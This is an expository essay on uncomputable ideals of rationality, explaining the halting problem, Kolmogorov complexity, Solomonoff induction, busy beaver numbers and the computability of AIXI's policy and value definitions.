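# Whether uncomputable ideals of rationality and value can guide bounded systems

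## The ideals in question and what makes them uncomputable

An uncomputable ideal of rationality is an exact definition of perfect prediction, perfect action or perfect value that no computer program can evaluate. The two best-known examples come from the mathematics of computation. Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts the next item in any sequence of data. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends it to an agent that acts. Philosophers have similar but less formal ideals, such as a reasoner whose beliefs never conflict or a person who has thought every moral question through to the end. Human beings and computers are bounded systems because their time, memory and computing power are finite. Whether and how a definition they can never fully apply could help them is disputed.

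### Programs and the halting problem

A program is a finite list of instructions that can be followed without judgement. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made this idea exact with an imaginary machine. The machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, which it scans one at a time. Its program is a table that fixes, for every state and every symbol on the square, what the machine prints, which way it moves and which state comes next. For example, a machine that prints 010101... forever needs only two instructions. In state A, it prints 0, moves right and goes to state B. In state B, it prints 1, moves right and goes back to state A. Because the table is finite text, another machine can take it as input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads any other machine's table and reproduces that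 machine's behaviour step by step. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is limited.

Some programs stop and others run forever, and it is often hard to tell which will do which. A program that searches the even numbers from four upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes will stop if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The halting problem is to write a single program that takes any program and input and correctly reports, in finite time, whether that program would stop on that input. No such program can exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the popular proof in a few lines, roughly as follows.

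Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any program stops on a given input. We could then easily write another program, D, that takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P would stop with its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is run on its own text, it therefore runs forever if H outputs that it will stop, and stops if H outputs that it won't. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

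Turing's machines were meant to print infinite decimals, and in 1936 he proved that no machine can determine whether any given machine will keep printing digits forever. The slightly different version about stopping had become folklore among programmers by the time Strachey (1965) wrote *An impossible program*, a letter to a computing journal. Strachey said he had never seen a proof in print, though Turing had given him one in a railway carriage in 1953.

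Turing showed that a sequence can be clearly defined even though no program can print it. In his example, the machines are numbered, and the nth digit of the sequence is 1 if machine n goes on printing digits forever and 0 if it does not. Every digit has a definite value. Turing allowed that people might work out any particular stretch of digits, one new method at a time, but no single procedure works for every digit. Uncomputable means that no program returns the right answer for every input in a finite amount of time.

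### Uncomputable and intractable

Many problems are computable in principle but intractable, meaning that the time or memory needed to solve them grows too fast to be practical. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, remark that chess, go and backgammon become trivial with infinite computing power, since a program could expand the whole tree of possible games. Chess needs only a finite amount of computing power, though an absurdly large one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

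A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, yet no Turing machine can solve the halting problem. The phrase "infinite computing power" therefore blurs the difference between problems that take a huge but finite amount of computation and problems that no program can solve. A chess program can find the right answer and stop within a number of steps whose upper limit can be worked out in advance. For the halting problem, no program can work out in general how long one would have to wait to be sure that a given program will never stop, and one that has run for a trillion steps may still stop at the next.

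These results concern Turing machines, and a brain or some more capable device might not share their limits. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can do any calculation a person could do by following rules. Nobody can prove the thesis, because it equates an informal notion with a formal one, but the evidence for it is good. Several definitions of calculation that mathematicians devised independently cover exactly the same functions, and nobody has found a counterexample.

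The bolder physical Church-Turing thesis holds that no physical process computes more than a Turing machine. The logician Robin Gandy extended Turing's analysis from people to discrete mechanical devices, but he left analog machines aside. Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) showed that the halting problem would become solvable with finite resources if there were closed timelike curves, which are paths through spacetime that lead back to their own past, but none are known to exist. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls the view that nature is computable hard to evaluate, which seems right. The theorems about programs do not depend on the physical thesis, but the step from "no program can do this" to "no brain or machine can do this" does, and so does the assumption that any data one might meet come from a source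 that a program could imitate.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, since a short program can print a zero a million times. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be output by a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

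The length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant (the invariance theorem), because a fixed interpreter lets one universal machine run programs written for another. Sterkenburg warns against relying on this theorem too heavily, because for a given string one can choose two machines that make the difference arbitrarily large.

No program computes Kolmogorov complexity. If one did, and it were ten thousand bits long, a slightly longer program of, say, eleven thousand bits could go through all strings in order of length, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would be an eleven-thousand-bit description of a string that has no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for a longer starting program if the million is replaced with a large enough number.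 Searching for the shortest program that prints a string also runs into the halting problem, because some shorter candidates will still be running and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever finish.

Solomonoff's idea was to turn program length into probability. Let coin flips supply the program for a universal machine U, and ask how likely it is that the output starts with the string x. A particular program p with a length of |p| bits comes up with probability 2 to the power of −|p|. The answer is the Solomonoff prior:

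$$M(x) := \sum_{p:\; x \sqsubseteq U(p)} 2^{-|p|}$$

The sum includes every program p whose output starts with x, except those that extend a shorter program already in the sum. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The predicted probability that a 1 comes after x is M(x1) divided by M(x), the fraction of the total weight that belongs to programs whose output continues with a 1.

If the data so far are twenty zeros, every program whose output begins differently is eliminated. The remaining programs include one that prints zeros forever and one that prints twenty zeros and then switches to ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that the constant program takes 10 bits and the switching program takes 25, since it has to contain the number twenty and an extra instruction. Their weights are then in the ratio 32,768 to 1, and if there were no other programs, the probability of another zero would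 be about 0.99997. The real sum has infinitely many other terms, but it works in the same way, with the data eliminating programs and length determining the weight of each one that remains. The prediction also depends on the choice of machine U. On a machine whose basic instructions made switching at twenty easy, the prediction could favor a one instead. According to Sterkenburg, this dependence is widely seen as a main challenge for the theory.

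The formula counts as an ideal because of a theorem about its long-run predictions. If a computable source produces the data, even a random one such as a coin with a computable bias, the predictions converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1. Sterkenburg calls this property universal reliability. The predictions also converge quickly. Leike and Hutter cite a bound of E + O(√E) on the total number of errors, where E is the number of errors that a predictor would make if it knew the source from the start, so the number of extra errors grows no faster than the square root of E.

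However, M is uncomputable. A program that has printed ten zeros after a billion steps may print an eleventh or may never print anything again, and the value of M for eleven zeros depends on which it does. Adding up the weights as the outputs come in gives a running total that approaches M(x) from below, but there is no general way to tell how much is still missing.

### AIXI and definitions of value

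AIXI adds choice to prediction. Time runs in cycles. In cycle t the agent takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a percept *e*ₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*ₜ, a number between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the coming percepts for any sequence of actions. The universal mixture, for which Leike and Hutter write ξ, averages over a huge class of environments, including every computable one, with weights that a universal machine fixes much as in the Solomonoff prior. An AIXI agent with a lifetime of m cycles then picks

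$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\bigl(r_t+\dots+r_m\bigr)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

This is easiest to read from the right. The factor ξ is the weight of a whole sequence of percepts, given the actions after the double bar. The bracket is the total reward from now to the end. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum picks the best action at that point in the light of everything that has happened before. (In versions without a final cycle, later rewards count for less, so that the total stays finite.)

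A small example shows how looking ahead can lead an agent to explore without a separate rule in favour of exploring. An agent has two cycles and pulls one of two levers in each. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives 1 in the first of two possible environments, which has weight 0.4, and always gives 0 in the second, which has weight 0.6. An agent that looked only one cycle ahead would pull left, because the expected reward from the right lever is only 0.4. Over two cycles, the best plan that starts with the left lever gives a total of 1. If the agent starts with the right lever, it can earn 2 in the first environment, or get 0 in the second and then switch to the left lever for 0.5. The expected total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, so it is better to try the right lever first. AIXI performs this calculation over infinitely many environments, and because it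 needs the universal mixture to do so, no program can carry out the calculation exactly.

The formula takes rewards as inputs and doesn't specify what deserves one. A value definition is meant to fill that gap with an exact formal expression for how good each outcome is, whether or not anyone can evaluate the expression. For example, one might define the value of an outcome as the score a given person would settle on after deliberating without a time limit. The project MetaEthical.AI attempts a definition in this general spirit. Even determining whether the deliberation would ever settle is much like the halting problem.

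### What such ideals are for

People usually state an ideal that nobody can carry out in order to separate what the right answer is from how to find it. For example, we can define perfect play in chess in a few lines by scoring the finished games and working backwards, with each side picking its best move. No program follows that definition through from the opening position, but everyone who writes a chess program knows what its shortcuts are meant to approximate. Leike and Hutter present AIXI for the same purpose. They ask how one could solve the problem of artificial intelligence with infinite computation, and they grant that AIXI "can only serve as an ideal".

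Solomonoff hoped that his theory would be "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. Sterkenburg compares this hope with ideal epistemology, the study of norms of rationality that real reasoners cannot satisfy but might approximate. He thinks the advice to approximate Solomonoff's ideal has little more substance than the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether anyone needed all the mathematics for that. The comparison with chess also has a weakness. A chess program wins or loses, and in endgames with few pieces one can compute perfect play and check the program's moves against it. There is no general way to check an approximation of M(x) against the exact value.

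Whether such definitions can guide a bounded system is therefore three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

Whether a bounded system can get near the ideal is largely a mathematical question, and the answer may differ for prediction, action and value. For some uncomputable quantities, a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer, though it can never confirm that it has reached it. For others, no program can do even this. Leike and Hutter think an ideal of a perfect agent would be useless as a guide to practical research if no program could approach it through such guesses.

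Getting closer to an ideal does not always improve a system's results. A weak chess player who copies the first moves of a master's sacrifice but cannot follow it up does worse than one who plays safe, even though the copied moves are closer to the master's game. Whether a closer approximation helps depends largely on how one measures closeness and on what the system does with an answer that is almost right.

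Philosophers disagree about whether an ideal that nobody can meet binds anyone. Many accept that "ought" implies "can", and on that principle it is hard to see how a reasoner could be at fault for failing to compute the uncomputable. Yet people call an inconsistent set of beliefs a defect, even in someone who had no means of finding the inconsistency. The dispute is over what a norm is, so better theorems about approximation would not settle it.

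## What it means to approach an answer that cannot be computed

### Guesses that converge

The number π is computable, even though no program can finish printing its digits, because a program can get as close to it as anyone asks and then stop. One way is to add up the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + ..., whose running totals fall alternately above and below π, so the error is always smaller than the next term. To get within 0.001, a program can add up 2,000 terms, check that the next one, 4/4001, is less than 0.001, and stop. The series converges very slowly, but anyone using it knows at each step how large the error can still be.

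More generally, a function f is computable if some program can take any input x and any margin of error, output a number within that margin of f(x), and stop. Limit computability is a weaker property. A function is limit computable if there is a program φ that takes the input x and a stage number k, returns a guess φ(x, k) in finite time, and satisfies

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\varphi(x,k)=f(x)$$

For any margin of error, the stage-k approximations must eventually come within that margin of f(x) and stay there, but they need not show how close they are at any given stage.

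The function f is lower semicomputable if the guesses never fall as k grows, which makes each one a lower bound, and upper semicomputable if they never rise, which makes each one an upper bound. A function with both kinds of approximation is computable, because a program can run the two side by side and stop once the gap is smaller than the margin. The series for π works this way because its totals alternate between too high and too low. Each quantity in this section has only one of the two kinds of approximation.

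Leike and Hutter describe a limit-computing program as an anytime algorithm, which has a preliminary answer ready whenever it is interrupted. A chess program that has to move when its clock runs out works like this. They add that a limit-computing program's answer will be close to the correct one if it has run for long enough, but that we do not know how long that is. Replacing the first trillion guesses with random numbers would not change the limit, so convergence alone implies nothing about any guess that a bounded system will reach.

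### Waiting for a program to halt

Let f(P) be 1 if the program P halts and 0 if it never does. We can approach f(P) by running P for k steps, then guessing 1 if it has halted and 0 otherwise. If P never halts, the guess is always right. If P halts, the guess changes once as k increases, from 0 to 1, and is right from then on. The function is therefore lower semicomputable. But while the guess is 0, we cannot in general tell whether it will change.

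The busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how long someone can wrongly guess that a machine will never halt. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and only the symbols 0 and 1 can take before it halts, if it starts on a tape full of 0s. S(2) is 6, S(3) is 21 and S(4) is 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Its program is a table with only ten entries, yet someone who had watched it run for 47 million steps would still be wrong to guess that it will never halt.

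For decades nobody could rule out that some other five-state machine ran for more than 47,176,870 steps before halting. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that this number was the maximum. An online collaboration proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how its members determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and used a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof) to verify the whole argument. Running the machines would not have been enough. One of them enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and 13 machines needed individual proofs. Anyone running a five-state machine can now stop waiting after 47,176,870 steps, because a machine that is still running then will run forever.

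No one has such a rule for six states. According to the history in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the best lower bound on S(6) was 436 steps in 1964 and more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ in 2010. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys found the machine behind the current record:

$$S(6) > 10\uparrow\uparrow 10\uparrow\uparrow 10\uparrow\uparrow 8$$

The expression 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. A second tower has 10↑↑8 tens, and a third has as many tens as the value of the second. The machine halts only after more steps than the value of the third tower, so no computer could simulate it step by step to the end. People know it halts because they have worked out rules that compress huge numbers of steps into one.

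Such rules do not always show whether a machine halts. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-state machine called Antihydra exactly, using two whole numbers, a and b, which record the lengths of blocks of 1s on the tape. If b is even, a goes up by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2. If b is odd and a is above zero, a goes down by 1 and b becomes (3b + 3)/2. If b is odd and a is zero, the machine halts. From the starting pair (0, 4), the machine moves to (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36) and so on.

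If b were even or odd at random, like a fair coin flip, a would rise by an average of half a unit per round and drift away from zero. After eight rounds a is 10, and under the same assumption the chance of ever halting from there would be about one in 200. Antihydra therefore probably runs forever, but nobody has proved it. An observer who ran it alongside the record machine would see that neither had halted yet and guess 0 for both, which is wrong for the record machine and probably right for Antihydra.

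Dos Santos and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, used an automated system to find and formally prove similar rules for eleven more six-state machines. Whether those machines halt is also still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki cites a list of undecided six-state machines, which had 608 entries on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once.

### Kolmogorov complexity from above

Any program that prints a string puts an upper bound on the string's Kolmogorov complexity, so here the guesses start high and fall. Take the 1,000-bit alternating string 010101..., with invented program lengths. A program that contains the whole string and prints it might take 1,010 bits, which gives the first bound. A search then looks for shorter programs. At stage k, it runs each of the first k programs, in order of length, for k steps. If one of them prints exactly this string and halts, and is shorter than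 the current bound, its length becomes the new bound. Since k keeps growing, every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. At some very late stage, a 60-bit program that prints 01 five hundred times halts, and the bound falls to 60.

A person who noticed the pattern could have written the 60-bit program straight away. Either way, nothing indicates that 60 bits is the minimum. A 45-bit program that will eventually print the string by some roundabout method may still be running. Confirming the minimum would require showing that each of the roughly 10¹⁸ shorter programs either never halts or prints something else.

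The bound is always a whole number, so it can fall at most 1,010 times. The guess about halting can change at most once. Knowing how many changes are still possible does not help, because any of them may come after any number of steps.

The bound can also stay far from the true value for a long time. An ordinary file compressor looks for a few kinds of repetition and finds none it can use in the first million decimal digits of π. Its bound is therefore about 3.3 million bits, the space needed to store a million digits with no pattern, even though a short program can compute all of them.

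An upper bound that can only fall is still useful, because 60 bits will suffice for the alternating string whatever the search finds later. Some proposals for attributing values to an agent compare two complexities, and the comparison has no such guarantee. Suppose the current bounds are 60 bits for one string and 80 for another. The first string seems simpler, but the order reverses if the second bound later falls to 40. The difference between two complexities is still limit computable, but successive guesses can move up or down, so no guess is guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the difference.

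### Why no program can say how long to wait

Suppose that f is limit computable and that some program W takes an input x and a margin of error and outputs a stage from which all the guesses are within that margin of f(x). Then we could compute f to any margin by running W and taking the guess at the stage it gives. So if f is uncomputable, W cannot exist, even though the guesses converge and a sufficient stage therefore exists for every input and margin. For the series for π, such a program does exist, because we can tell from the size of the next term when to stop.

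Very generous waiting times don't solve the problem, because any computable upper limit on the necessary stage could be used in place of W. For halting, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proves a stronger result in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, that the busy beaver numbers eventually overtake every computable function. Suppose we wait f(n) steps for any machine with n states, where f is a computable function such as a tower of n tens. We can build a machine that writes n on its tape, calculates f(n), idles for more than f(n) steps, and halts. The calculation and idling need a fixed number of states, and writing n needs a number that grows only like the logarithm of n. For every large enough n, the total is less than n, so the machine is small enough for the rule to cover but halts after the deadline.

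Waiting times can still be known in individual cases. The waiting time for the five-state machines is known because people studied all of them. Every other finite collection of machines also has a waiting time, even if nobody ever finds it. But the proof for five states does not yield a method for six. Similarly, a bounded system that relies on a limit-computable quantity may have good reasons to trust its guess in a particular case, but it cannot get them from convergence alone.

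### Chaitin's theorem

A proof could replace a waiting time, as it did for the five-state machines. For Kolmogorov complexity, Gregory Chaitin proved a theorem in the early 1970s that limits how far this can go. It applies to any consistent formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules from which no contradiction follows, if a program can list the system's proofs and the system contains enough arithmetic to verify finished computations. For each such system there is a constant L such that the system contains no proof that any particular string has a complexity greater than L.

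The argument resembles the proof that complexity is uncomputable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a program needs 5,000 bits to list every proof in the system. With 200 more bits, it can find the first proof that some string x has a complexity greater than 10,000, print x, and halt. If such a proof existed, this 5,200-bit program would print x, so x would have a complexity of at most 5,200 and the proven statement would be false. The system would also contain a proof that the statement is false, because the program's run can be written out as a finite calculation. The system would therefore be inconsistent. If the system is consistent, L is at most 10,000 in this example.

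Upper bounds are easy to prove, since one only has to exhibit a program and run it. Lower bounds above L can never be proved, even though they are almost always true. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, but no proof in this system could show that any particular record's complexity exceeds even 10,000 bits.

The theorem does not rule out a proof that 60 is the final value for the alternating string, because 60 is far below L. The obstacle is that such a proof would have to settle about 10¹⁸ shorter programs, whereas the five-state proof covered 181 million machines. The constant L depends on the programming language, so it does not measure the strength of the axioms.

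Aaronson similarly proves that a sound formal system can determine only finitely many busy beaver numbers. His proof uses a machine that goes through all the proofs in the system and halts if it finds a contradiction. The machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the machine runs forever. A proof of the value of S(n), for any n at least as large as the machine's number of states, would let the system prove that the machine runs forever, so the system cannot prove any of those values.

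For the usual axioms of set theory, Blanchard and colleagues report a machine of this kind with 748 states, and later ones with 636 and 432 states that still await verification. The true threshold may be far lower. After the record of June 2025, Aaronson wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether he should now conjecture that the value of S(7), S(8) or S(9) is already impossible to determine from these axioms, though he says this is a guess.

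### The arithmetical hierarchy

Some questions are harder than the halting problem, and no program can even make guesses that converge to their answers. The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions by how many times "there is" and "for every" have to alternate in front of a condition that a program can check. "P halts" means that there is a step t by which P has halted. "P runs forever" means that for every t, P has not halted by step t. Given any one value of t, a program can check whether P has halted by then. Two phrases of the same kind in a row count as one, and a phrase that ranges over a fixed finite set does not count, since a program can check every case.

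| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | there is | Does P halt? |
| Π₁ | for every | Does P run forever? |
| Σ₂ | there is, for every | Does P print only finitely many digits? |
| Π₂ | for every, there is | Does P keep printing digits forever? |
| Σ₃ | there is, for every, there is | Does P halt on every input from some number onwards? |
| Π₃ | for every, there is, for every | Does P run forever on infinitely many inputs? |

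A question belongs to the class Δₙ if one can write it in both forms of level n. Δ₁ contains the computable questions. If some value of t confirms the answer whenever it is yes, and some value confirms it whenever it is no, a program can try values one after another until it finds one that confirms the answer.

Δ₂ contains the questions whose answers are computable in the limit. Suppose a program's yes-or-no guesses eventually settle. The final answer is yes exactly when there is a stage after which every guess is yes, which is a Σ₂ condition. It is also yes exactly when every stage is followed by a later one at which the guess is yes, which is a Π₂ condition. The two conditions differ if the guesses waver forever, but they agree if the guesses settle, so the question is in both Σ₂ and Π₂.

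The same scheme covers functions with numerical values if we ask whether f(x) is greater than a given fraction q. When f is lower semicomputable, this question is in Σ₁, because the rising guesses at f(x) eventually pass q if the answer is yes, but we may never be able to confirm a no.

Turing's original 1936 question, whether a machine keeps printing digits forever, is in Π₂ and is not limit computable. The proof is a variation on the one for halting. Suppose a program G could make successive guesses about any program and always settle on the right answer. We can then write a program D that runs G on D's own text. Whenever G's current guess is "prints forever", D prints nothing at that stage, and whenever the guess is "stops printing", D prints a digit. If the guesses settle on "prints forever", D prints only finitely many digits, and if they settle on "stops printing", D prints forever,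 so G is wrong about D in both cases.

Any other question of the form "for every, there is" can be turned into a question about whether a program prints forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a program of this kind. Applied to twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13), it would look for a pair above 1, print a 0 when it found one, look for a pair above 2, print another 0, and so on. It prints forever if and only if there are infinitely many twin primes. If there are only finitely many, its last search never ends. An observer who sees no new 0 for a long time cannot tell a slow search from an endless one. Unlike with halting, the evidence can keep changing direction without limit.

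Another way to understand the levels is to imagine an oracle, a device that correctly answers every halting question in a single step. A program with this oracle could answer every question in Σ₁ and Π₁, but it could not tell in general whether programs that use the same oracle halt. Those are the questions in Σ₂. An oracle for Σ₂ would leave questions in Σ₃ open, and so on without end. Leike and Hutter point out that limit computability is the highest level an ordinary Turing machine can approach, and they use this hierarchy to measure how uncomputable Solomonoff induction and AIXI are.

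## How far Solomonoff induction and AIXI lie beyond computation

### Predictions from the Solomonoff prior

The Solomonoff prior M is lower semicomputable, because the running total of program weights for a string x can only rise. But predictions are ratios such as M(x1)/M(x), and the estimate of a ratio can rise or fall as the totals for both numbers rise towards their final values.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the totals so far are 0.008 for x1 and 0.010 for x, so the prediction is 0.8. Finding a program that prints x0 then adds 0.006 to the total for x, and the prediction drops to 0.5. Later, finding a program that prints x1 adds 0.014 to both totals, and the prediction rises to 0.73.

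The ratio converges because M(x) is never zero, so the predictions are limit computable. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that these predictions are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg later found another proof, which Leike calls "much simpler and more elegant" in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

Sterkenburg supposes, for contradiction, that some program could produce rising lower bounds on the predictor's probability of a 1 after any string. Another program could then use these bounds to build a sequence. It runs the bounds for the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on in parallel until one of them passes 0.5, then writes that string followed by a 0. This search must end, because a sequence of endless ones is computable and the predictor converges on every computable sequence. The program then repeats the process, adding ones until the probability of another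 1 has provably passed 0.5 and putting a 0 there. Every search ends, so the whole sequence is computable. But at each of its infinitely many zeros, the predictor's probability of a 1 was above 0.5. The predictor therefore fails to converge on a computable sequence, which contradicts its universal reliability.

The proof needs lower bounds because once a rising lower bound passes 0.5, the true probability must also be above 0.5. If the guesses could fall again, we might write a 0 because of a guess of 0.6 that later drops to 0.1, and the 0 would then match the prediction.

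### Programs that stop printing

Some programs print x and then nothing more. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so the predicted probabilities of a 0 and a 1 add up to less than 1. If M(x) is 0.010, M(x0) is 0.004 and M(x1) is 0.005, the predictions are 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to only 0.9. Mathematicians call a function with such gaps a semimeasure. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can determine which programs cause the gaps, so we can't simply leave those programs out.

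Solomonoff fixed this by rescaling the predictions at each step to add up to 1, which turns 0.4 and 0.5 into about 0.44 and 0.56. The rescaled prior is still limit computable but no longer lower semicomputable, which means that no program can produce lower bounds that rise toward its exact values. If a program could, the lower bounds on all the alternatives to an outcome would give an upper bound on that outcome, because the probabilities add up to exactly 1. The prior would then be computable, but no computable predictor is universally reliable.

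The other repair, the measure mixture M̄, counts only the programs that print forever. Whether a program does so is a Π₂ question, which Turing posed in 1936. A sum can be easier to approximate than its terms, so proving that M̄ is not limit computable takes a further argument. Leike and Hutter built a special universal machine for this. For every number n, the machine has a short program that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then works through an endless series of searches, printing another 0 each time one succeeds. If no search gets stuck, the program prints forever and adds 2⁻ⁿ⁻² to M̄ for its opening string. The rest of the machine treats every string like its mirror image, in which zeros and ones are swapped. Comparing M̄ for the opening string with M̄ for its mirror image therefore shows whether the extra weight is there. If computable guesses converged to M̄, this comparison would answer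 every Π₂ question in the limit, which is impossible.

| Version of the prior | Probability of a whole string | Prediction of what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| M, which counts all programs | lower semicomputable (Σ₁) | limit computable (Δ₂) |
| M, rescaled to add up to 1 | limit computable (Δ₂) | limit computable (Δ₂) |
| M̄, which counts only programs that print forever | not limit computable (Π₂) | not limit computable (Δ₃) |
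| M̄, rescaled to add up to 1 | not limit computable (Δ₃) | not limit computable (Δ₃) |

None of these quantities belongs to a lower class than the table lists, though for both versions of M̄ the proof covers only certain universal machines. The neater definition, which excludes every program that stops producing output, is therefore the one whose values no program can converge to.

### AIXI and the problem of ties

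AIXI's universal mixture ξ is lower semicomputable like M, and it has the same gaps, because some environments stop producing percepts. But we want to compute a policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

No program can compute AIXI's policy, whichever universal machine supplies the weights. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If the policy were computable, there would be a computable environment that runs it, gives no reward as long as the agent follows it, and gives full reward forever once the agent deviates. This environment has some fixed weight w in AIXI's mixture. An AIXI agent placed in it would receive no reward and would learn to expect almost none from continuing to follow the policy. But the mixture would assign deviating a value of at least w. AIXI would therefore eventually deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

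Whether a program can at least approach the policy is harder to determine, and ties are one obstacle. Suppose a program produces guesses that converge on the value of each action, and always picks the action with the highest current guess. If one action is better than the others, the program eventually settles on it. But if two actions tie for best, their guesses may keep switching order, and the program may never settle on either.

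Leike and Hutter use this to show how hard exact optimality can be. In a version of their construction that uses twin primes, an agent has two levers and must prefer the left one in a tie. The right lever always gives a reward of 1. When the agent pulls the left lever, the environment picks a whole number i, starting from 0, with probability 2⁻ⁱ⁻¹, searches for a pair of twin primes above i, and gives a reward of 1 when it finds one. If there are infinitely many twin primes, every search succeeds and the levers tie, so the agent must pull left. If there is a last pair, the left lever has an expected reward slightly below 1, so the agent must pull right. An agent that does this for all questions of the same form answers every Π₂ question, so its policy is not limit computable.

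In this example, an agent could ignore twin primes, always pull right and lose nothing. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring the agent to break ties in one fixed way. Even if there is a last pair and the agent pulls left, its expected loss is tiny unless that pair is very small, and we already know of enormous twin primes.

Leike and Hutter therefore settle for an epsilon-optimal policy, whose value is always within a chosen margin epsilon of the best attainable. They round the values to a grid before comparing them. A simpler rule with the same effect is to keep the current action until the guess for another action's value exceeds the guess for the current one by more than a small margin, then switch to the action with the highest guess. Once the guesses have nearly converged, the switching stops, and the remaining action's value is within the margin of the best. The margin can shrink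 towards zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent's value converges on the optimal value.

### AIXI and the problem of survival

An epsilon margin is not enough for AIXI as Hutter originally defined it for an infinite future. His definition takes the total reward up to cycle m, averages it over all the sequences of percepts that last until m, and then lets m grow without limit. Leike and Hutter call this the iterative value. For an agent at the start of its life, and leaving out a constant factor, it is

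$$V=\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}(\gamma_1r_1+\dots+\gamma_mr_m)\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

Here ν is the environment, or AIXI's mixture of environments, and the discount factors γ give later rewards less weight. If the environment ends before cycle m, no sequence of percepts reaches m, and the sum leaves out the rewards the agent has already received. The iterative value therefore includes only the rewards in futures that never end.

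This can lead to absurd choices. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. The iterative value of the first action is zero, so the agent chooses the second.

It also makes the agent's choices harder to compute. Leike and Hutter construct a mixture in which one environment has a weight of 1/2 and all the others together have at most 1/8. In that environment, the first observations encode a program P. The left lever then gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle. The right lever gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, but the environment delivers each reward only after P has printed another digit. If P prints forever, the right lever has a value of 1, and if P ever stops, it has a value of 0, however many rewards came before. The levers' values therefore differ by 1/2 in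 that environment and by at least 1/2 × 1/2 − 1/8 = 1/8 in the mixture. An agent with a margin of 1/9 has to choose the better lever, so its choices reveal which programs print forever. No program's guesses can converge on all of these choices.

The recursive value counts every reward with the probability that the agent receives it, whatever happens afterwards:

$$W=\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}\gamma_m r_m\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

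If P stops after a million digits, the agent loses only the rewards that would have come after the first million. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, all the rewards after the first twenty cycles add up to about a millionth of the total. An agent with a margin of 1/9 then only needs to know how far P gets in the first few cycles. While it waits, it can't know whether P will print those digits, but that question is like the halting problem, and guesses at the answer converge.

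Since rewards are never negative, each further cycle can only add to W, so the sum is lower semicomputable. The value after a given history is this sum divided by the weight of that history. The weight is also lower semicomputable, so the ratio is limit computable for the same reason as the predictions from M. By combining the recursive value with an epsilon margin, Leike and Hutter obtain an epsilon-optimal AIXI that is limit computable and has an infinite horizon.

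Leike and Hutter give better computability as their reason for changing the definition, and they don't want to debate whether an environment can really end. But the example with the 0.01 is also a good reason for the change, since an agent meant to maximize expected reward shouldn't disregard a reward it is certain to get. The recursive value also gives the agent a reason to survive. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per cycle, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the environment before the reward arrives. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3.

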